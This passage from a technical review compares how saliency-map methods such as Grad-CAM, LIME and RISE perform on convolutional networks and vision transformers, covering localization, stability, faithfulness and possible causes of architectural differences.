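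| PVT-v2-B2 | attention from every token to a coarser copy of the grid |
| MaxViT-S | attention inside blocks and across a sparse grid over the whole image |
| MobileViT-v2 | a mixture of convolution and attention |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | linear attention |

They computed maps for the predicted class on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet pictures. They measured the maps' localization, stability, faithfulness and concentration, and the time taken to compute them. Two of the methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP (which passes relevance backwards through the attention layers), ran only on ViT-B/16, so 11 methods can be used to compare networks.

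The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so a difference between two of them may come from size rather than design. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about which combinations fail, not about how badly. They also ran everything with a single random seed. A bigger limitation for comparing transformers with convolutional networks is that they tested only one purely convolutional network, ResNet-50, and left out ConvNeXt.

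### The Pointing Game

The Pointing Game is a localization test that looks at one pixel per map. The tester draws the smallest upright rectangle around the object's outline, and the map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside. The score is the share of pictures with a hit. These are some of the results:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
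| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

All 11 methods scored higher on ResNet-50 (average 0.92) than on ViT-B/16 (average 0.73). Swin-B beat ResNet-50 only with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Daroya and colleagues found the reverse order with COSE.

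The rectangles cover 59 per cent of the picture on average, so a pixel chosen at random scores about 0.6. The plain gradient on ViT-B/16 scores barely higher than this, and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 scores slightly lower. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to linear attention. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both reach at least 0.90 on the same network, so it isn't unusually hard to explain.

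The high scores mean less than they seem to, because the test is easy. Most of the rectangles are large and near the centre, so almost any compact map that peaks near the middle gets a hit. A method that highlighted the middle of every image would probably score well. Eight of the 11 methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

### Brightness inside the outline

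Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer a second score, the Energy-Based Pointing Game. It uses the whole map and the exact outline of the object:

$$\text{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} M_i}{\sum_{i} M_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the map's value at pixel i, so the score is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the object. The objects fill 18 per cent of the picture on average, and a random map scores 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues computed this score for six methods:

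| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but measures how much the gradient varies across the noisy copies instead of averaging it. It equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, although Grad-CAM scored nearly perfectly in the Pointing Game. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B falls from 1.00 to 0.51, so about half of the map's brightness lies outside the object.

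A score of 0.5 is better than it sounds. If the object filled exactly 18 per cent of every picture, a map scoring 0.51 would be nearly five times as bright on the object as on the background. The plain gradient's map would be 3.6 times as bright on the object for ResNet-50 and only twice as bright for ViT-B/16.

ResNet-50 still leads both ViT-B/16 and Swin-B with all six methods. Its lead over ViT-B/16 is large for the gradient methods but only 0.02 for Grad-CAM. MaxViT-S has the best Grad-CAM score of all, 0.60, so the result doesn't extend to every network with attention.

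### When the network uses the background

Like other localization tests, both versions of the Pointing Game penalize an accurate map when the network relies on the background. Lower localization scores for transformers could therefore mean either that their maps are less accurate or that transformers rely more on the background. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring what the network relies on without using a saliency map.

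Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this by adding random noise either to the object or to the background. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with an outline for every object. If a network's accuracy is $a_{fg}$ with noise on the object (the foreground) and $a_{bg}$ with noise on the background, its relative foreground sensitivity is

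$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so networks with different tolerance for noise become comparable. For example, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A positive value means that the network depends more on the object.

When the noise was weak, transformers sometimes had lower values than ResNets, which means they depended relatively more on the background. As the noise became stronger, the transformers' values rose while the ResNets' stayed about the same. Some of the brightness outside the object in a transformer's map may therefore be correct, especially for clean photographs like those in the Pointing Game.

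Moayeri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with the outlines. On average, the overlap was similar for all the kinds of network. On the five measures of overlap in the appendix, ordinary ViTs generally scored lower, and ViTs trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions, scored lowest. The transformers' maps also looked much patchier than those for ResNets, which usually had one or two clusters. The researchers hesitated to conclude much from this because the results varied between measures and there were clear exceptions.

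Among those exceptions, ResNets trained to resist adversarial images (pictures altered to cause mistakes) had Grad-CAM maps that fell well on the object, but they had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity in the study. DeiTs, which are transformers trained with heavy image augmentation, also had well-aligned maps, although they depended less on the object than ordinary ViTs did. In both cases, the maps gave the wrong impression of how much the networks depended on the object compared with others. Good alignment with the object is therefore weak evidence that a map is right, and this also applies to ResNet-50's lead in the Pointing Game.

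### Rankings that change with the network

The best saliency method on ResNet-50 may not be the best on a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their Pointing Game scores on each network and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17.

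They measured faithfulness with faithfulness correlation, which tests whether hiding random sets of pixels changes the output most when those pixels have high scores in the map. They then used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and tests whether some rank higher more consistently than expected by chance. The methods clearly differed in localization and stability, but the test found no significant difference in faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57).

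The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the picture, so hiding it can hardly have changed the output. Nishankar and colleagues also used only 20 sets per picture. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual pictures had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, so a single picture's score looks like chance. The researchers limit their conclusion to these settings, and larger sets and more repetitions might reveal differences between the methods.

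The printed scores also cast doubt on Nishankar and colleagues' statement that every score uses the full set of 1,000 pictures. Averages of such scores over 1,000 pictures should vary by chance by only about 0.007, but those in the table typically lie about 0.03 from zero. Chance variation would be about this large with 50 pictures, although real differences between methods could also cause it. In the Pointing Game, all 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which is extremely unlikely with 1,000 pictures but unavoidable with 50. The scores for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B don't show this pattern. If some scores used fewer pictures, small gaps between networks mean little, and random error may have lowered the correlation between rankings.

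### Max-Sensitivity

To measure stability, Nishankar and colleagues used Max-Sensitivity, for which lower is better, unlike the sensitivity in COSE. They made three slightly altered copies of each picture and recorded the largest change in the map. The averages for ResNet-50 and two of the transformers were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
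| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

RISE hides random parts of the picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. Of the 11 methods, only RISE was more stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. Two methods, RISE and Grad-CAM, were more stable on Swin-B than on ResNet-50.

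Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are more stable on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16 here, which fits their higher consistency on convolutional networks in the COSE study. But stability doesn't guarantee a high COSE. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ has the best Max-Sensitivity of all 11 methods, yet it had the lowest average COSE of any method-backbone pair. ViT-B/16 may have scored higher on COSE partly because its maps change more easily.

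Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 was more stable than anything in the table, with a score of 0.09. However, its maps are nearly flat, and it scored only 0.64 in the Pointing Game. Much of its stability comes from highlighting so little of the image, as it would for a uniform grey map.

### The unstable denominator in Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ scored about the same as Grad-CAM on Swin-B but nearly nine times worse on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues explain this by the way the two methods weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM takes a plain average of the gradients, in which random ups and downs tend to cancel. Grad-CAM++ first gives each position (i, j) in feature map k its own weight:

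$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\, \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

Here $Y^c$ is the score for class c and A contains the feature values. The second derivative is the rate of change of the gradient, and the third derivative is the rate of change of the second.

The weight becomes unstable when the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel. Suppose the second derivative is 1, so that the first term is 2. If the sum is −1.9, the weight is 10. If the sum is −1.99, the weight is 100, and if it is −2.01, the weight is −100. A tiny change in the picture can therefore turn a large positive weight into a large negative one.

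Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens most where attention connects all the tokens, because the sum then collects many terms with different signs. Where attention is local, they expect few terms and a denominator safely above zero. The scores partly support this explanation. Grad-CAM++ was much less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S, which have global attention, and about equally stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2. But on the two EfficientViTs, which also connect all positions, its averages in the main results were no worse than Grad-CAM's.

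The formula doesn't quite match the argument, though. The third derivative is the same in every term of the sum, so the terms can differ in sign only if the feature values do. The sum also covers all positions in every network, whether attention is local or global. In ResNet-50, the last block ends with a ReLU, so its feature values are never negative and can't cancel one another. Token values in ViT-B/16 can have either sign. The denominator may well cause the instability, but the experiments measured only the maps, so the role of global attention remains a hypothesis.

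A few pictures also dominate the averages. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pictures, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 18.1 but a median of only 2.0. The worst picture scored 523, which accounts for more than 5 points of the mean. On another 12 pictures, Grad-CAM++ produced constant maps, which contain no information. On MaxViT-S, this happened for 78 of the 100.

Even the median of 2.0 is about ten times the value of 0.19 on ResNet-50, so the instability of Grad-CAM++ is real. The result for Grad-CAM is less secure. In the repetition, its mean on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, slightly better than the 0.32 on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and layer, because they used their own code for the repetition and the pytorch-grad-cam package for the main results. But they describe the same layer of ViT-B/16 in both cases, so the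 software is the more likely cause. The code thus appears to determine whether Grad-CAM is seven times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 or just as stable.

### Stability on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested stability with more convolutional networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They trained four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT) on skin lesion images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The eight networks had similar accuracy, between 91 and 95 per cent.

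In the adversarial test, an algorithm searched for a change to the picture that would lower the scores of the most important pixels in the map. It could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and had to keep the predicted class the same. In the natural test, the researchers reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise. The table shows the average SSIM between the maps before and after the change, calculated from the printed results. The adversarial column covers all three kinds of picture, and the natural column covers skin lesions.

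| Method | Networks | Adversarial | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | four convolutional | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM | four convolutional | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM++ | four convolutional | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| AttnLRP | four transformers | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LibraGrad | four transformers | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The researchers ran eight methods only on the convolutional networks and two others only on the transformers, because some of the eight have known problems with transformers. AttnLRP's lead over SmoothGrad in the adversarial test could therefore come from the method, the networks or both. The closest match is between Grad-CAM++ on convolutional networks and LibraGrad on transformers, because Repetto and colleagues combined LibraGrad's corrected gradients with Grad-CAM++. These two are about equal in the adversarial test, and the convolutional networks are ahead in the natural one.

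In the natural test, compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions from 91 to 77 per cent, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 14 per cent of the pictures. By Daroya and colleagues' criteria, the maps for those pictures should change, but such changes count as instability in the averages.

Comparisons among convolutional networks are cleaner because the saliency method stays the same. When contrast was lowered, which hardly affected accuracy, Grad-CAM's SSIM was 0.92 on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, 0.86 on VGG-16 and 0.60 on ConvNeXt. As in the COSE results, ConvNeXt differs so much from ResNet-50 that neither can represent convolutional networks in general.

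### Agreement with human attention

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with the parts of the picture that people consider important. Morrison, Mehra and Perer did this in *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (2023) for 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 classes. They used attention masks from an earlier user study, which had combined many people's choices into one mask per photograph. They measured intersection over union, the area that the map and the mask share divided by the total area they cover. XRAI, the second method, scores whole regions of a picture.

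| Network | Kind | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| Swin (small) | transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT (small) | transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

With XRAI, the maps for the convolutional networks agreed with people more than twice as well as those for the transformers. With Grad-CAM, only Swin did better than the convolutional networks, and its lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant. CaiT had the lowest Grad-CAM score of the four models, and the two transformers averaged 0.18, slightly below the convolutional networks' 0.20. Morrison and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that the transformers did better with Grad-CAM.

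All of these overlaps are small, and a network may use different parts of a picture than people do. The scores also depend on the layer chosen for Grad-CAM, a choice the researchers describe as ambiguous.

### Radiologists and the pneumothorax study

Asking people whether a map helps them is a different test, because a map can be useful even if it shows that the network is wrong. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), Wollek, Graf and colleagues asked three radiologists to look for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in 160 chest X-rays. The radiologists first saw each X-ray with the network's prediction, then saw a saliency map as well and rated how useful it was.

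For 70 X-rays the map came from Grad-CAM and for another 70 from TMME, a method that combines attention weights and gradients across the layers of a transformer. The other 20 maps were artificial or random. With three radiologists, this gave 210 ratings for each method:

| Network's prediction | TMME useful | Grad-CAM useful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, pneumothorax present | 47 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Correct, no pneumothorax | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
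| Wrong | 41 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| All | 99 of 210 (47%) | 82 of 210 (39%) |

Both kinds of map explained the same transformer, so the difference between 47 and 39 per cent isn't evidence about which architecture is easier to explain. Wollek and colleagues nevertheless write that the result supports using transformers for chest X-rays. They also trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and compared its accuracy with the transformer's, but the radiologists rated no maps for it. The test that the researchers call "interarchitecture reproducibility" compared maps from a larger and a smaller ViT, not from a transformer and a convolutional network.

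Even as a comparison of methods, the result is uncertain. The two methods were practically equal when the network had correctly found a pneumothorax, and almost all of the difference comes from wrong predictions. The methods were also tested on different X-rays. The gap of 8 percentage points would be about 1.7 standard errors if all 210 ratings were independent, but they weren't fully independent, since the same three people rated every map. Wollek and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and don't claim statistical significance.

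The maps did help uncover a fault in the network. On some X-rays, both methods marked a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, instead of the pneumothorax itself. In a discussion after the study, the radiologists said maps like these had helped them understand the network's weaknesses.

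## What can make two architectures score differently

With Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 has an average COSE of 68.7 per cent and ResNet-50 has 58.5 per cent. Grad-CAM may describe ViT-B/16 more accurately. Or the two networks may reach their decisions in different ways, in which case equally accurate maps can get different scores. The cause may also be something other than architecture, such as how the networks were trained.

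### The resolution of the map

A cell in a Grad-CAM map is 32 pixels wide on ResNet-50 and 16 pixels wide on ViT-B/16. Suppose a bird's head fills exactly one cell in the middle of ResNet-50's grid, and the picture then shifts by 16 pixels, or half a cell. The head now lies across two cells. If the map divides the score evenly between them, the bright area becomes twice as wide and half as bright. Shifting the map back centres this area on the head again but doesn't make it narrower. Along that row of the grid, the correlation between the old and new maps is 0.65, or 0.89 if the software blends neighbouring cells when it enlarges the map.

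The same shift is exactly one cell on ViT-B/16's grid, so the contents of each patch move intact to the next position, except at the edge. If the saliency map moves with them, it lines up perfectly with the original map once the software undoes the shift.

The finer grid has this advantage only for some shifts. A shift of 8 pixels is half a cell for ViT-B/16, and a shift of 32 pixels is a whole number of cells on both grids.

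Resolution can't be the main cause of the gap, because Swin-T has the same coarse grid as the two convolutional networks but scores only 2.1 points below ViT-B/16 with Grad-CAM. The transformers' lead is also just as large with Integrated Gradients, which gives every pixel its own value.

### Gradient noise from pooling and strides

Methods that pass gradients back to the pixels have a different problem. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) split the maps from different methods into waves of different frequencies and averaged the strength of each frequency over 1,000 pictures. Maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency content, meaning fine, rapidly varying detail, than maps from methods that use only the network's outputs. Grad-CAM fell in between.

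The researchers traced much of this high-frequency detail to max-pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient is passed backward, all of it goes to the position that held the largest value. In a 2 by 2 window, one position receives a gradient of 1 and the other three receive 0, whereas average pooling would give each position ¼. Across the whole grid, max-pooling produces a pattern like a checkerboard. In a ResNet-50, the high-frequency content jumped at the max-pooling steps, even before training, and the jumps largely disappeared when the researchers substituted average pooling.

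Strides can have a similar effect. A stride is the distance a filter moves at each step. If a filter 3 pixels wide moves 2 pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the gradient alternates between stronger and weaker values.

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes the high frequencies from the gradient before the method computes its map. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, using 1,280 ImageNet pictures, and tested the result on 1,280 others. Faithfulness here is the insertion score minus the deletion score. For instability, lower is better. These are the results for ResNet-50:

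| Method | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, filtered | Instability, original | Instability, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The network is the same before and after filtering, so the improvement in the first four rows must come from the method. Some caution is necessary because the researchers tuned the filter to do well on this kind of faithfulness test. A separate measure, faithfulness correlation, hardly changed.

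The filter helped ViT less than it helped convolutional networks, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that something else affects maps for transformers. A corrected version of a method may therefore suit some networks better than others. ResNet-50 has a max-pooling step near its input, but ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViT-B/16 do not. If this noise lowered COSE, ResNet-50 should score worst with the four methods that use pixel gradients. It scores worst with Integrated Gradients, Guided IG and SmoothGrad, but slightly higher than ConvNeXt with BlurIG.

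Pooling noise is a real fault in the maps, but it probably isn't the main reason for the difference between the families. Noise should mainly lower consistency, whereas the transformers' lead in COSE comes mostly from sensitivity. In Nishankar and colleagues' localization tests, the plain gradient also did better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16.

### Stray tokens and methods that suit transformers poorly

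Large transformers can produce another kind of misleading spot. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a few tokens in many of these networks have far larger values than the rest. These tokens tend to lie in plain background areas, such as sky, and hold information about the whole picture instead of their own patch. A saliency map that treats each token as a location may therefore highlight empty sky. The network does use that token, but the evidence may lie elsewhere in the picture.

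Darcet and colleagues solved this by training the transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The network could then store the global information in the registers, and the stray values disappeared from the patches. In the DINOv2 family of self-supervised transformers, the problem appeared only in the larger models, so it may not affect a network the size of ViT-B/16. Stray values should also make the maps for transformers worse, so they can't explain a higher COSE. They are a more plausible reason for poor localization.

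Attention maps also contain milder noise. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue in *There is More to Attention* that many methods made for convolutional networks transfer poorly to vision transformers. Their method builds on attention rollout but keeps the attention heads separate and retains only values well above each head's average. This removes weak background values, although it would keep a stray token that attracts unusually strong attention.

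On a ViT that classified photographs of Mexican buildings, they measured these levels of instability (lower is better):

| Method | Uses the class score | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyar and colleagues' method | no | 1.76 |
| Attention rollout | no | 2.34 |
| Ayyar and colleagues' method with gradients | yes | 3.59 |
| AttnLRP | yes | 6.11 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 6.22 |
| Gradient times relevance | yes | 13.51 |

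The same kind of network can look stable or unstable depending on the method. The two most stable methods ignore the class score, so they would produce the same map for "colonial" and "modern". Adding class information to Ayyar and colleagues' method doubled its instability. A comparison that uses the most stable method for each architecture would therefore favour maps that can't distinguish between classes.

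Most of these problems should not affect LIME directly, because it needs only the network's outputs. The transformers' lead in COSE is smaller with LIME than on average across all seven methods, as expected if part of the gap comes from how the methods process each network. But the lead is even smaller with Guided IG, which relies on gradients throughout, so the LIME result is only weak evidence for this explanation.

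### How many parts a network uses together

To find out whether the networks themselves decide differently, we need evidence that doesn't come from the saliency methods under test. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) obtained such evidence in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches, blurred most of them, and searched for minimal sufficient sets, the smallest sets of unblurred patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. A picture usually has several such sets, because a network may recognize a bird from its head alone or from its wing and tail.

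Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence. If many subsets do, the network adds up evidence from several parts, and losing one part lowers its confidence only gradually. They call this behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few patches at a time and several different combinations will do.

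| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ConvNeXt clearly groups with the transformers by number of subsets, and nearly does in the COSE table. But it has more sufficient sets than Swin-T, and they are smaller, as in the newer ResNet-50. ConvNeXt therefore shows some of both kinds of behaviour. The distilled DeiT-S is a transformer that behaves like a convolutional network, so attention doesn't determine the result.

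The subset counts exaggerate the differences. A set of 6 patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, but a set of 12 has 4,094, so a few pictures with large sets can dominate an average. Networks also differ in how much accuracy they lose when patches are hidden. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DeiT-S remained 70 per cent accurate with half of the picture missing, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. Some of ResNet-50's low count may therefore come from its poor accuracy on altered pictures, a problem that Hesse and colleagues reduced by training on pictures with missing patches.

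### The role of normalization

Jiang and colleagues next changed ConvNeXt and Swin-T step by step to find which design choices mattered. They reduced the filters in ConvNeXt from 7 by 7 to 3 by 3 and shrank Swin's attention windows in the first two stages. Then they replaced layer normalization with batch normalization or group normalization, which rescales groups of features within one image.

| Version | Subsets, ConvNeXt-T | Subsets, Swin-T |
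|---|---|---|
| Original, with layer normalization | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller filters or windows | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller, with group normalization | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller, with batch normalization | 673 | 943 |

Reducing the filters or windows cut the number of subsets by about 40 per cent. Switching to batch normalization cut the remainder by almost 80 per cent in both networks. In ConvNeXt, this second drop can't come from smaller sufficient sets, because their number and size hardly changed. The changes did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet.

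Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few very active features dominate because it rescales each feature separately, without balancing features against each other. Their measurements of the last block of ConvNeXt fit this explanation. They describe the effect as a tendency during training, which would explain how distillation can produce the same behaviour in a transformer with layer normalization.

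This matters for COSE because ResNet-50 is the only one of the four backbones that uses batch normalization, and it has the lowest average score. The other three score within 3 points of one another. Normalization type therefore fits the COSE results at least as well as the split between convolutional networks and transformers does. Nobody has yet shown that changing the normalization changes COSE, and any such effect could come through the saliency method as well, because layer normalization also disturbs the balance of the gradients.

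### Why a correct map can jump

As with the photograph of two dogs, a network that can use alternative sets of evidence can have unstable maps even if the saliency method makes no mistakes. Suppose a network computes two scores for "gull", one from the head and one from the wing, and its final score is the larger of the two. For the original photograph, the head scores 5.0 and the wing 4.8, so the gradient map highlights only the head. If a change of contrast lowers the head's score to 4.7 and leaves the wing's at 4.8, the map highlights only the wing, even though the final score has fallen by only 0.2 and the label is the same.

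Another network adds the two scores. The gradient weights both equally, before and after the change. If the map instead divides the credit in proportion to the scores, the head's share falls from 51 to 49 per cent, which would hardly be visible. Both maps are correct, but the second network has much better consistency.

But this example doesn't explain ResNet-50's low COSE. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary ResNet-50 had fewer alternative sets than Swin-T. Daroya and colleagues also didn't find that convolutional networks were less consistent overall.

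Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different networks use the same parts of a picture. They computed a map for one network, revealed the highest-scoring pixels first, and measured how quickly a second network's confidence rose. Maps from older convolutional networks worked well for all the others, but maps from ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks, which suggests that the older networks rely on a narrower range of features. ConvNeXt and its variants formed a group separate from both the transformers and the other convolutional networks. That group included the variant with batch normalization, so normalization may change how a network combines evidence without making it use the same evidence as a ResNet.

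Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet-50 gave 82.9 per cent accuracy, against 82.1 per cent for the best of the three alone. The small gain suggests that the networks use partly different information, in which case their correct saliency maps should differ too.

### Effects of training

Training can change the maps even if the architecture stays the same. In the comparison of sufficient sets, the ResNet-50 variant with newer training had 11.0 sets per picture and the ordinary version had 6.8. This is larger than the difference between the ordinary ResNet-50 and Swin-T.

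The loss function, which measures a network's errors during training, matters too. Gairola and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found that the training of the final classification layer affected the quality of the maps more than the method of pre-training did. Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy improved the maps. Cross-entropy is usually computed from softmax probabilities:

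$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

If we add the same quantity $h(x)$ to the score $y_c$ of every class c, the factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla y_c$ to $\nabla y_c + \nabla h$, so two networks can give the same probabilities for every picture and still have different gradient maps. If $\nabla h$ is large, the shared term makes the maps for different classes more alike, which could lower sensitivity. With binary cross-entropy, each score becomes a separate probability, so adding $h(x)$ would change the predictions and training can penalize it.

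Daroya and colleagues found little difference in COSE between supervised and self-supervised pre-training, which fits the finding that the final layer matters more. A loss that all the networks share can't by itself make their scores differ, but it may affect some designs more than others.

Arrighi and colleagues' comparison of cross-entropy with a supervised contrastive loss shows how large the effect of training can be. On ResNet-50, the contrastive loss made the Grad-CAM maps for different classes more alike but raised their continuity (stability under faint noise) from 0.38 to 0.61.

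We can combine the two properties as COSE does, replacing consistency with continuity and sensitivity with 1 minus the SSIM between classes (SSIM is 0.20 for cross-entropy and 0.34 for the contrastive loss). This gives 51.5 per cent for cross-entropy and 63.4 per cent for the contrastive loss. These aren't COSE scores, because they come from different tests, but the 12-point gap on one architecture is more than twice the 4.7-point gap between the two families in Daroya and colleagues' study.

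The loss may not explain all of this difference. The contrastive training also used stronger changes of colour, greyscale conversion and blur, which may have made the maps more stable. The resulting networks were less accurate, at 85.9 per cent compared with 89.2. Another contrastive loss, the triplet loss, left continuity almost unchanged at 0.39, so contrastive training doesn't always help.

### Agreement between networks that predict equally well

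Two networks that predict equally well may still produce different saliency maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using 1,367 AI-generated pictures that people had rated for how authentic they looked. The researchers kept the weights of six convolutional backbones fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated the training ten times per backbone, with different random seeds and data splits.

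The Grad-CAM maps agreed well within each backbone, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Agreement between backbones was generally weak. For a method that hides small squares of the picture, the correlations between backbones were close to zero on average, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, where they reached 0.35. LIME maps also agreed much better within a backbone than between backbones.

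The study's design favors high agreement within a backbone. The backbone never changed, so the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were identical across the ten versions, and only the weights given to them could differ. Retraining the whole network could produce much larger differences, so the study doesn't show how stable maps are across ordinary training runs. It also includes no transformers.

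The weak agreement between backbones doesn't show that the maps were wrong, either. DenseNet-161 and Barlow Twins, a self-supervised ResNet, predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. But if two sets of predictions each have a correlation of r with the same ratings, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. For r = 0.63 this is −0.21, so two equally accurate networks could in principle give largely unrelated predictions, and their equal accuracy places almost no limit on how different their maps can be.

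Re Depaolini and Hasson also found direct evidence that the networks used different information. Ratings of authenticity and technical quality were closely related. Once they controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). EfficientNet-B3 predicted the original ratings slightly less well than the VGG networks, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.20 with authenticity after the same adjustment. The VGG networks had apparently learned to predict technical quality, so an accurate saliency map for them should mark different things from one for EfficientNet-B3.

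### Controls for a fair comparison

A test of whether architecture itself affects the maps would have to control for these causes:

| Possible cause of a gap | Control |
|---|---|
| Grid size | Reduce all maps to 7 by 7 cells as an additional comparison, and test shifts of 32 pixels, which are whole cells on both grids |
| Gradient noise | Filter the gradients with a cut-off chosen for each network on separate pictures, and include a method that needs only outputs |
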